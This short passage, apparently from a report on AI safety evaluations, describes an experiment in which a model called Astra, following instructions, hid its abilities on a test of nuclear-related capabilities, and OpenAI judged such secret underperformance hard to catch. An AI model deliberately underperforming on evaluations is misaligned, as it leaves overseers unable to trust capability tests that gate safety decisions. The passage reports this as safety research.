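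OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would hide an ability without being told to. Even so, the result makes a low score on a test of nuclear abilities weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for earlier models.
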